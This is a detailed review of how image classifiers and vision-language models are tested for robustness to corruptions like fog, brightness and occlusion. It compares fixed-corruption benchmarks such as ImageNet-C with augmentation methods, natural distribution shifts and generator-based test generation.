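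Very large training sets seem to remove the benefit. The largest network trained on the 3.5 billion Instagram images had an mCE of 45.7 before the adjustment and 47.3 after it.

Vision transformers mostly don't use batch normalisation, so newer methods adjust other parts of the network. *NEO* shifts the network's internal features back towards their usual centre. This raised ViT-Large's accuracy from 62.6% to 67.2% in fog, but only from 80.2% to 80.6% under brightness. The method in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.4 points in fog and 1.6 under brightness, but lowered it by 0.3 under contrast.

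Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting scores both with and without adjustment. This seems right, because an adjusted network has already been exposed to the test corruption, so comparing it with an unadjusted one would be unfair.

### Models that take images and text

Many current models answer written questions about a picture instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. ImageNet-C doesn't test this, so researchers have applied similar corruptions to the pictures in question-answering benchmarks. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises several of these projects. In one of them, MMRobust-Bench, which uses 14 corruptions and seven benchmarks, robustness correlated only weakly with accuracy, whereas accuracy explained most of the differences in mCE among the classifiers of 2019.

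A question also gives a model clues that a photograph alone doesn't. "What colour is the traffic light?" has few plausible answers, and a model can guess one without using the picture. A small drop in performance under fog may therefore mean that the model barely relied on the picture.

This problem affects a driving study from October 2026. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models with up to ten billion parameters, small enough that they might run in a car. Three are general models, and two (DriveFusionQA and Nvidia's Alpamayo) are for driving. The four corruptions, with strengths drawn at random for each image, were:

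- Glare, a bright spot at a random place. At the strongest setting, a disc 540 pixels across turns completely white.
- Fog, a blend of the picture with a random cloud, which leaves between 20% and 60% of the contrast. Like ImageNet-C fog, it ignores distance.
- Motion blur, in a horizontal direction.
- Lens occlusion, two to four ellipses filled with a heavily blurred version of the picture. They look more like smudges on a lens than black squares do, and they keep some of the colour underneath.

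None of the corruptions lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests. The models scored only 45.5% to 55.8% on the uncorrupted images, and the questions had two to four options. Asking the same questions with a blank picture would show how much of that accuracy depends on the image.

The corruptions did more damage on 1,117 questions from NuScenes-QA, which ask what is in the scene, how many there are and where. These are the accuracies in percent:

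| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |

Fog lowered the scores of four of the models by 1.5 to 2.8 points. DriveFusionQA scored slightly higher with each corruption than with none, which suggests that it made little use of the images. Glare was the most harmful corruption for the three general models, but some of those errors may not be real, because the white disc can cover the pedestrian that a question is about.

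Mammen and colleagues also tested whether the models' confidence predicted which answers were correct. One measure is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For Qwen on the NuScenes questions, fog lowered this from 67.0% to 61.9%, although accuracy dropped by only 1.5 points. For a car, this could matter more than the lost accuracy, because a car can slow down if low confidence reliably signals that it can't see well. Qwen was also badly overconfident on uncorrupted images, with average confidence almost 50 points above its accuracy.

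The study's two other sets of questions add little. One has only 50 questions, so Qwen's rise from 42% to 50% under glare is just four more correct answers. The other asks for distances and directions, and every model scored below 20% on its clean questions.

Finally, Mammen and colleagues tried a method that strengthens the parts of the picture a model already attends to. On the driving theory questions, Alpamayo gained 7.8 points in fog but also 7.4 on clean pictures, so the method mostly helped it use pictures in general. The clearest exception was Qwen on the NuScenes questions, where the method recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points lost to glare and made almost no difference on clean pictures.

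## Whether corruption scores predict performance on real images

A manufacturer whose network scores well on fog wants to know how it will perform outside the test. No list of corruptions covers every change that will occur in a camera's images, so it matters whether robustness to one corruption brings robustness to others. It also matters whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to unaltered photographs.

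### Training on other changes

Training on altered copies of the training images is called data augmentation. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, trained networks on changes that are not part of ImageNet-C, as its rule requires, and then measured their errors on the benchmark. For each training image x, their program does the following:

1. It builds three chains of one to three random operations, such as a rotation, a sideways shift or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels).
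2. It applies each chain to x, which gives three altered pictures A₁, A₂ and A₃, and averages them with random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends the average with the original in a random proportion m:

x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃).

4. It makes two such blends and adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty compares the network's class probabilities for the original and the two blends with their average, and it is zero only if all three match.

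A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, and blending keeps it close enough to the original for the label to hold. The researchers left out noise, blur, brightness, contrast and Cutout's erased squares, so that training and test had no operation in common. These are the results for ResNet-50, with errors on the corruptions as percentages of AlexNet's:

| Training | Clean error | Fog | Brightness | Contrast | mCE |
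|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 75 | 65 | 79 | 80.6 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 64 | 56 | 70 | 72.7 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 67 | 58 | 58 | 68.4 |

AugMix lowered the error on all 15 corruptions. The error fell most on contrast, by 21 points, and least on brightness, by 7. The blending may explain the contrast result. When m is 0.5, the blend halves the original's differences between neighbouring pixels, so the network trains on faint versions of objects even though no operation reduces contrast directly.

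AutoAugment uses combinations of operations selected by a search program, here excluding those that overlap with ImageNet-C. It did better than AugMix on fog and brightness, despite its worse mean corruption error (mCE). Someone who cares mainly about fog could therefore pick the wrong network by relying on mCE.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also used ImageNet-P, a set of short videos in which a picture gradually changes. The score is how often the network's answer changes from one frame to the next. For videos that slowly brighten, AugMix lowered this score from 65% to 46% of AlexNet's.

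Cutout didn't have this effect. Averaged over four network designs, it lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 5.4% to 4.9% but raised the error on CIFAR-10-C slightly, from 29.0% to 30.2%. AugMix lowered the CIFAR-10-C error to 12.5%. The comparison shows that training on images with missing regions prepares a network poorly for fog and noise. It doesn't show whether Cutout helps with occlusion, because CIFAR-10-C contains no black squares.

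### Corruptions chosen to be different

AugMix and ImageNet-C share no operations but can produce similar images. For example, averaging several shifted copies of a photograph looks very similar to motion blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found that networks trained on overlaid geometric changes did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while networks trained on overlaid colour changes did not.

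To measure how alike two changes are, they used an ordinary network's last hidden layer, which turns a picture x into a list of numbers h(x). The effect of a change t is its average shift in those numbers over 100 pictures:

f(t) = average over x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ].

The distance from a training method A to a corruption c is then

d(A, c) = the smallest value of ‖ f(a) − f̄(c) ‖ over all sampled changes a in A,

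where f̄(c) is the average of f over 100 random versions of the corruption. They sampled 100,000 changes for each method. The formula takes the smallest distance because a few similar examples are enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

They then took nine basic operations, trained networks with all 512 possible subsets, and compared each subset's distance from a corruption with the network's error on that corruption in CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions the rank correlation was above 0.6, so networks trained with operations closer to a corruption usually made fewer errors on it. A larger subset has more chances of landing near any corruption, which might account for some of this. But individual operations also had the specific effects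 one would expect. For example, adding solarising, which produces bright pixels, brought the training closer to impulse noise and had little effect on its distance from motion blur.

Brightness was an exception. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies too much from picture to picture for their measure to capture it. Distance also failed to predict how well AutoAugment performed on fog. The general finding is therefore less well supported for brightness and fog, two of the corruptions most relevant here.

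For a harder test, they programmed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on the old one. The last column below gives the improvement on the new set as a share of the improvement on the old one, both measured against ordinary training.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain kept |
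|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. It matched AugMix on ImageNet-C, but nearly all of its gain disappeared on the new corruptions. DeepAugment passes each image through another network with distorted weights, which changes the images in a wide variety of ways. When combined with AugMix, it kept much more of its gain.

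One of the new corruptions hides parts of the picture in a checkerboard pattern, which makes it the closest in either set to black-square occlusion. AutoAugment lowered the error on it from 49.4% to 43.8%, perhaps because its rotations and shifts leave empty areas in the picture. A network trained on specially designed noise had an error of 56.9%. It came from a separate training run with different settings, but the result suggests that robustness to noise may not help with occlusion at all.

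The ten new corruptions are also a small sample. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were barely better than ordinary training, while AugMix still had a lead of about 3 points.

### Photographs that nobody altered

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues, compared 204 networks under 213 test conditions. The natural tests used unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs gathered in the same way as the original ImageNet test set.

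More accurate networks do better on almost any photographs, so the researchers subtracted what clean accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the original images).

β is a line fitted to 78 ordinarily trained networks, on a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. Suppose ordinary networks with 80% clean accuracy usually get 68% of the new photographs right. A network with the same clean accuracy that gets 70% right has an effective robustness of 2 points. If its clean accuracy were higher, and ordinary networks at that level also got 70%, its effective robustness would be 0.

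On ImageNetV2 the line fitted almost perfectly. Here are four versions of ResNet-50, with corruption accuracy averaged over a longer list of 38 corruptions:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| Cutout | 77.1% | 43.8% | −0.65 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |

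AugMix gained 9 points on corruptions and a quarter of a point on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The smaller gain may be chance, since another ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an effective robustness of −0.36. Across the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variance.

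Scores on some individual corruptions were more informative than the average score. Brightness was among the better predictors of performance on new collections of photographs. But networks trained on brightness changes had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs, so Taori and colleagues warn against treating the link as causal. A good brightness score may indicate a generally capable network, but it becomes less reliable as an indicator once developers train specifically to improve it.

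The low correlation is limited evidence against corruption tests. Among networks with more than 76% clean accuracy, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranged only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points, which left very little variation for any test to predict. More importantly, a fog test could fail to predict accuracy on ImageNetV2 and still predict accuracy on photographs taken in fog, because ImageNetV2 is not a collection of foggy or badly lit photographs.

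### Where the gains did carry over

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion with four new collections. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. To control for clean accuracy, they tested variants of the same ResNet-50 and compared each one's error on renditions with its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes:

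| Training | Photographs | Renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Against pixel perturbations | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

DeepAugment with AugMix made far fewer errors on renditions and almost the same number on photographs, so better clean accuracy can't explain the improvement. Like relative mCE, the gap alone is a bad way to choose a network, because the network in the last row has the smallest gap but makes the most errors on both sets.

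The researchers also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, so the researchers concluded that the benchmark tracks real corruptions. They had no comparable set for fog or brightness, so the evidence comes from blur.

Two other collections gave little evidence that corruption scores predict performance on real images. A network trained on North American shopfronts had an error of 27.2% on similar pictures and 56.7% on French ones, and AugMix only lowered these to 26.6% and 55.4%. DeepFashion Remixed, a collection of clothing images, includes a test set with heavy natural occlusion. Training with erased rectangles raised the score on that set from 41.2 to 42.6, but the score on ordinary test pictures rose by about as much, from 77.6 to 78.9. AugMix and a method that repaints images in artistic styles scored slightly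 higher on the occluded pictures without erasing rectangles.

The occlusion result is hard to interpret, though. The training pictures had medium occlusion, and the score also fell sharply, to 51.5, on pictures with little or no occlusion. The test sets may differ in other ways besides how much of the clothing is hidden.

The two studies disagree more about conclusions than about data. When Taori and colleagues applied their measure to ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Both groups therefore found a large gain on renditions, and both found other natural changes where such training hardly helped. Mintun and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that gains carry over when the real change looks like the artificial one. Distorted textures have something in common with paintings, but fog and noise don't resemble French architecture. Mintun and colleagues didn't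 test this explanation on natural images.

### Sorting corruptions by cause

Even when a synthetic corruption looks like a real one, scores on it may not predict performance on real images. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies each corruption by its visible effect and by where it usually arises: the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing, or data transfer. Fog belongs to the environment and reduced contrast to image processing, while extra brightness can come from either. Obstructions have their own group, usually with an environmental cause.

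A corruption's cause determines how it varies. Blur from a badly focused lens depends on distance, while blur from image processing is often the same across the picture. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector can handle a benchmark's blur and still fail when the lens is out of focus. They acknowledge that assigning one main cause to each corruption is a simplification, since low contrast can also come from the weather.

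Researchers applied 59 artificial changes from three software collections to 5,000 everyday photographs and measured how much each one altered the picture. One measure, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. Between severity 1 and severity 5, it rose from 0.21 to 0.40 for ImageNet-C fog and from 0.16 to 0.69 for fog from a collection that simulates camera failures. Severity 5 fog is therefore not comparable between the two collections.

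A larger change to the pixels doesn't necessarily make a test harder. At the strongest ImageNet-C settings, the typical change, converted into grey levels, is about 86 for brightness and 58 for contrast. Yet AlexNet makes far more errors under reduced contrast.

In a collection of 24 image changes designed for research on picture quality, the two meant to obscure parts of the image had no measurable effect at any severity, on any of three measures. The software probably returned the pictures unaltered. A detector would get a perfect occlusion score on such a test, so testers should look at some of the pictures the software produces before trusting the scores.

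All 59 changes are artificial, including the simulated camera failures. The taxonomy can help a tester choose a corruption with the right cause, but the study doesn't measure whether this choice makes the score a better predictor of performance on real photographs.

### Which older conclusions still hold

The warning from Mintun and colleagues still applies. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness, so many current scores could depend on how closely the augmentations resemble the test corruptions. It also reports that features which stay stable under corruption become rarer in a network's deeper layers, for both fog and Gaussian noise. The two corruptions may expose the same weakness in the network, but this finding doesn't show that improving robustness to one would improve robustness to the other.

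The view that ImageNet-C scores predict performance on real images has held up less well for fog. A 2025 study by Agnihotri and colleagues found that scores in artificial fog were only weakly related to scores in real fog. In 2026, Mohamed and Huang found that training on more realistic artificial fog did not improve performance on real foggy roads. Neither result contradicts the finding about blur.

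Training on larger collections of images was the main exception to the poor results in the 2020 comparison, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The best network reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another, trained on 300 million images, had no effective robustness. Large collections seem to help with corruptions in general. A network trained on about a billion Instagram images had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, so its performance didn't depend on the particular corruptions in the older benchmark.

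As with the app's brightness and contrast filters, though, such a network's training data may already have included the test conditions. Training on Instagram images lowered a large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues point out that Instagram contains many artistic renditions. Training on a ten times larger version of ImageNet barely helped ResNet-50. The same doubt applies to DINOv3's excellent corruption score from 2025. The correlation of 0.24 comes from networks built by 2020, so it can't establish whether corruption scores predict performance on real images for models like DINOv3.

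Subtracting the effect of clean accuracy is still good practice.

### What a manufacturer can infer

Suppose a manufacturer of delivery robots is choosing between two networks, and one has a much better ImageNet-C fog score. If neither developer trained on similar fog, the manufacturer can expect the higher-scoring one to cope with that kind of artificial haze on similar photographs. This is a sensible reason to try it first, but the score doesn't establish that the robot will recognise a cyclist on a foggy street or cope with a dirty lens.

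A good brightness score supports an even narrower claim, because the ImageNet-C brightness test only lightens pictures. It doesn't show how well the robot would do at dusk, when pictures are darker and the camera produces more noise.

To learn more, the manufacturer needs to compare several networks in real and artificial fog on the same streets, using pictures from the robot's own camera. The same comparison in poor light would cover dusk. It would also help to test the networks on a few corruptions that are kept secret from the developers and differ from those used in training.

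To claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would also need to test about 300 independent foggy scenes without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for randomly placed squares. Three hundred frames from one foggy morning wouldn't be independent, because they show much the same street in much the same fog.

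## Faults that a fixed list of corruptions misses

A network could handle fog, poor light and a dirty lens perfectly and still tell wolves from huskies by the snow on the ground. Changing the fog or brightness doesn't turn snow into grass, so those tests would never include wolves on grass and would miss the fault. Dunn and colleagues base their case against fixed corruptions on faults like this one. A test can only reveal sensitivity to something it changes, and with fixed corruptions somebody has to choose those changes in advance.

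They instead get the changes from an image generator, a neural network that makes pictures. A generator trained on photographs of wolves has learned many of the ways such photographs differ, so nobody has to write a rule for each difference.

### Changing a picture from inside the generator

The generator they used, BigGAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN). In GAN training, one network learns to make pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and the first improves until its pictures are hard to detect. BigGAN's 18 layers turn a class, such as "wolf", and a list of random numbers into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and changing the numbers produces a different picture of the same class.

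The early layers mostly control large features, such as the shape and position of objects, and the later ones control edges, materials and colours. Dunn and colleagues change only the first six layers:

1. The generator makes a seed image, and the program keeps it if the network under test classifies it correctly.
2. The program picks a wrong class as the target. It adds an adjustment pᵢ to the output of each early layer gᵢ, so that oᵢ = gᵢ(oᵢ₋₁) + pᵢ. Every adjustment starts at 0.
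3. The remaining layers turn the result into a new picture x, and the program computes

L = (highest confidence in any class except the target) − (confidence in the target) + c,

where c is a margin that the tester chooses.

4. The program follows the gradient of L back through both networks and changes the adjustments slightly to lower L. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until L is below 0, when the network gives the target class by a margin of more than c.

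Dunn and colleagues assume that the correct label stays the same if the adjustments are small in total. A small adjustment to an early layer can move a dog across a lawn, which changes thousands of pixels but not the correct label. In all 1,000 such tests they measured, the altered picture was further from its seed than the usual limits on pixel perturbations allow.

### Eight planted faults

Nobody has a full list of an ordinary network's faults, so Dunn and colleagues planted some. They trained classifiers on sets of several hundred ImageNet photographs, chosen and sometimes mislabelled to teach a false rule. In one set, every castle or palace was labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They confirmed that each network did well on photographs that fitted its false rule and badly on photographs that broke it.

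For each fault, they generated 100 tests in each direction and compared the pictures by eye. A test counted as a detection if the feature had visibly changed in the way the false rule predicts, such as snow turning to grass as the answer changed from wolf to husky. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, lists a fixed change that might expose the same fault.

| False rule | First class to second | Second class to first | Possible fixed test |
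|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | 68% | 36% | Black square over the background |
| Palace under clear sky, castle under cloud | 67% | 73% | Fog, perhaps |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% | Black square over the lit area |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% | Mirror image |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% | Mirror image |
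| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% | Saturation change |
| German shepherd if the tongue is in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% | Black square over the tongue |
| Orange with leaves, lemon without | 69% | 11% | Black square over the leaves |

Some of the low rates are probably due to the generator's limits. It often removed the leaves around an orange but rarely put leaves around a lemon, and Dunn and colleagues think it doesn't make many pictures of lemons with leaves. They also suspect that some networks learned a different shortcut from the one intended.

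The rates are hard to interpret because the paper gives no detection rates for networks without the planted faults. If the generator's castles tend to have cloudier skies than its palaces, making a palace more like a castle could add clouds even when the network under test ignores the sky. The lack of a control matters most for the lowest rates, since a handle might change sides in 15% of tests for reasons unrelated to the fault.

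### Would existing tests really score zero?

Dunn and colleagues put the detection rate of existing methods at 0%. For fixed corruptions, they argue this from the kind of changes the corruptions make, and they didn't run fog, brightness or black-square tests on the eight networks. The argument is almost circular under their definition of a detection, because fog can't move a handle and so no fog test can contain a moved handle.

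The claim looks wrong for the alp and the volcano. That fault depends on colour saturation, which a fixed saturation change would vary directly, and Dunn and colleagues list colour changes among the existing hand-written tests. Fog should work too, although they name artificial fog as a change that couldn't detect such faults. For example, a brown pixel of (200, 100, 50) has a saturation of 0.75, which is the gap between its highest and lowest values divided by the highest. An even blend with grey fog of 200 gives (200, 150, 125), which has a saturation of 0.375. A network that uses weak colour as its sign of a volcano could therefore change its answer when fog covers an alp.

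Mirroring a photograph would move a mug's handle to the other side and reverse the slope of a screwdriver without changing either label. VeriVis already included mirror images in 2017. If the networks learned the intended rules, mirroring should expose both faults in most photographs, whereas the generator's detection rates were between 9% and 21%. This prediction would be easy to check, but nobody reports running the test on the eight networks.

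A black square can hide a tongue or a lawn but can't add one. If covering the leaves around an orange changes the network's answer to "lemon", the network was probably using the leaves. This is weaker evidence than getting the same change with a natural-looking picture without leaves, because the network may be reacting to the square itself. Covering the snow around a wolf could show that the background affects the answer, but it wouldn't show that grass makes the network more likely to answer "husky".

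Fixed changes could therefore expose more of these faults than the 0% figure suggests. But it is easy to pick a mirror image after learning that the fault depends on which side a handle is on. The generator worked without that information, and its program searched only for wrong answers. This is the best argument for the method, because a developer testing a new network doesn't know beforehand what its faults depend on.

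Dunn and colleagues knew more than a developer would, though. They told the program which two classes to confuse, and they knew the planted fault when they inspected the pictures. A tester who didn't know it would have to notice that the handle had changed sides in about 15 of 100 pairs of pictures, among many other differences. Showing the pairs to people who hadn't planted the faults would test whether they notice such changes.

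### The comparison with pixel perturbations

The paper's experiment compares the generator only with pixel perturbations. Dunn and colleagues made two sets of tests that ordinary networks failed, one with pixel perturbations and one with the generator. They gave both sets to two versions of ResNet-50 whose training had included pixel perturbations. They reasoned that if the two methods found the same faults, training that fixed one set of failures should also fix the other.

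| Tests made against | Robust network | Accuracy on pixel tests | Accuracy on generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | First | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Second | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | First | 36% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 | Second | 32% | 22% |

The two robust networks classify 57.9% and 55.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so the pixel tests made against EfficientNet-B4 hardly affected them, but the generated tests did. Some of the generated tests may have had wrong labels, but if a fifth did, that alone would lower an accuracy of 57.9% only to about 46%.

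Networks trained to be robust can be harder to fool than an ordinary network with some changes and easier to fool with others. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, measured how much they had to adjust the generator's layers to force a chosen wrong answer. When they adjusted only the last six layers, which control fine detail, the robust networks needed average adjustments of 141 and 102, compared with 7.4 for an ordinary ResNet-50. When they adjusted only the first six, the robust networks needed 33 and 29, compared with 89 for the ordinary one.

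Training against pixel perturbations therefore seems to have made networks more sensitive to large-scale changes. The robust networks may have failed the generated tests partly because of weaknesses this training introduced, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that the original faults were different. It also doesn't show anything about fog or brightness. A closer comparison would train a network on fog, lighting changes and black squares, then check whether tests made with the generator still caused errors.

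### Where fixed corruptions are better

Fixed corruptions are much faster to run than generated tests. Each generated test took 0.8 minutes on average on a powerful graphics processor, so 200 would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. VeriVis tried 200 brightness settings on a photograph in five seconds. The hardware and networks differed, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

Fixed corruptions are also easier to repeat. ImageNet-C gives every network the same pictures. The generator method follows the gradients of one network, so two networks get different pictures, and a higher failure rate for one may just mean that the search went better. A tester can save and reuse the pictures, but they will still be aimed at the network they were made for. Fixed corruptions are easy to apply to other kinds of system too. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval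 Systems* (2026) uses changes in brightness, contrast and weather, among others, to test software that searches collections of pictures.

The label is also usually easier to check, because a fixed corruption starts from a photograph that people have already labelled, while a generated seed may not show the intended class. In the 2020 experiments, five people voted on BigGAN's unaltered pictures, all of which the network under test had put in the intended class. In a typical run, they judged 192 pictures and rejected 53, or 28%. Dunn and colleagues later described the same experiments as confirming that the generator consistently makes pictures people would label correctly, which is hard to reconcile with a 28% rejection rate.

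They also report that about 80% of the altered pictures kept the label of their seed. If that rate applies to the seeds people accepted, a tester who skipped the human check would get a usable test only about 58% of the time (0.72 × 0.80).

Between 15% and 40% of the errors DeepXplore reported were not real. Fixed corruptions can also make labels wrong, but a tester can look at a sample of fogged pictures and lower the maximum density for all of them. Each generated picture changes in its own way, so a tester who checks some of them learns less about the rest. Tightening the limit on the adjustments helps, but each test then takes more computing time.

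A failure on a fixed corruption is also easy to describe. If a network fails when a photograph gets darker, the developer can collect more dark photographs. Dunn and colleagues generated at least 200 failures of EfficientNet-B4 for each pair of classes, but found no simple rule behind them like the ones they had planted. They think networks often rely on features that people have no words for. If so, a generator can find failures that no human list would include, but the developer may have little idea what to fix.

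### What generators leave out

A generator can also produce only a limited range of changes, which depends on its training. GANs often fail to learn some kinds of picture in their training data, and some changes may be impossible to produce by adjusting their layers. Dunn and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their method "must not be relied on by itself".

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, argue that manually defined changes limit the variety of tests. They generated handwritten digits with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress pictures into short lists of numbers and to rebuild pictures from them. They fed it random lists and tested a network on the resulting digits. The network scored 99.67% on the generated digits and 99.15% on real ones, so the generated digits were slightly easier. Perhaps the generator made too few of the odd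 shapes that cause mistakes.

Generating and testing 300,256 pictures took about six minutes and produced 1,000 failures. Human inspection of those failures took another 28 minutes, more than four times as long, even though the pictures were tiny images of digits. Of the 1,000 failures, 663 were valid. Training the generator beforehand had taken five and a half hours.

A search can find difficult pictures faster than random sampling. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) search for lists of numbers whose pictures make the network uncertain. Their score also favours typical values, to keep the pictures realistic. The method looks for ordinary-looking pictures that the network gets wrong, and they present it as a complement to tests like those in DeepTest, where fog and rain change a scene dramatically.

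Changes made by a generative model can also resemble those on a fixed list. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) trained a GAN on handwritten digits, half of them blurred and noisy. They ranked the GAN's internal settings by how quickly each one lowered a network's confidence in the correct digit. Of the top ten, three added noise, three hid part of the digit, one made it fainter and three changed its shape.

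Seven of the ten settings therefore did roughly what a fixed corruption could do. The noise is unsurprising because the training pictures contained it, but nobody had added occlusion to them. ImageNet-C's elastic stretching can deform shapes, although Le Coz and colleagues write that ImageNet-C can't. However, the stretching follows the same rule whatever the picture shows, while a generator can bend one stroke of a 3.

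### Which generator works best

Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, starting from 100 generated pictures for each task. These are the numbers of failures that people judged valid and correctly labelled, with the larger of the two step sizes:

| Pictures | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN house numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
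| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The diffusion model did best on photographs of objects and worst on digits. The paper describes its lead over the GAN on CIFAR-10 as up to 32 times, but the figures are 37 and 5, which is a ratio of about seven and a difference of 32. The comparison also favours the diffusion model because it was a version of Stable Diffusion already trained on a huge collection of pictures, while the researchers trained the VAEs and GANs on each task's own data.

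The diffusion model's better pictures took far more time to produce. For pizzas, it needed an average of 12.5 rounds of 25 pictures to cause a failure, at about 1.9 seconds per picture, or roughly ten minutes. The GAN needed 48 rounds but took only 0.02 seconds per picture, or about 25 seconds in total. The GAN would therefore find more valid failures per hour, despite its lower success rate. A fixed corruption would be faster still, but the study didn't include any, so its results don't show how many of these failures a brightness or fog test would have caught.

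### Fixed and generated tests on the same networks

In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct comparison. They ran four tools on the same three networks, starting from 1,000 correctly classified pictures for each network. DeepHunter changes brightness, geometry and small pixel details, and uses neuron coverage to guide its search. Sinvad makes new pictures with a VAE. AdvGAN also uses a generator, but only to produce a small pixel perturbation for an existing picture. The percentages are the share of original pictures that each tool turned into at least one failure.

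| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time per ImageNet picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71% | 72% | 34% | 18 minutes |
| Sinvad | 89% | 52% | 100% | 9 minutes |
| AdvGAN | 99% | 84% | 32% | 1 minute |

Sinvad's perfect score on ImageNet is meaningless, because its VAE couldn't handle such detailed photographs and produced invalid pictures, some of them simply black. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found failures for more of the original pictures than Sinvad did, but it made many attempts on each one, and only 6% of its altered pictures fooled the network. Hand-written changes are quick to apply on their own, but DeepHunter took 18 minutes per ImageNet picture because a slow search controls them.

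The study doesn't separate brightness from DeepHunter's other changes. Mzoughi and colleagues measured similarity with software, though human judges would have been more reliable. They compared the tools' success rates, realism, variety and speed, but didn't compare whether the tools found the same faults.

On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter caused failures for 72% of the original pictures and Sinvad for 52%. These rates add up to 124%, so both tools must have succeeded on at least 24% of the pictures and at most 52%. Even the exact overlap wouldn't show whether the tools found the same faults. A network might fail on one version of a mug photograph because it is darker and on another because the handle has moved.

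Researchers could measure this better by deliberately training networks with false rules about lighting, backgrounds and the position of objects. They would then run fixed and generated tests on every network, giving both kinds of test the same computing time. People who didn't know the rules would try to identify them from the failures. The number of rules they identified from each set of tests, and from both, would show how much the two methods overlap and how much each adds.
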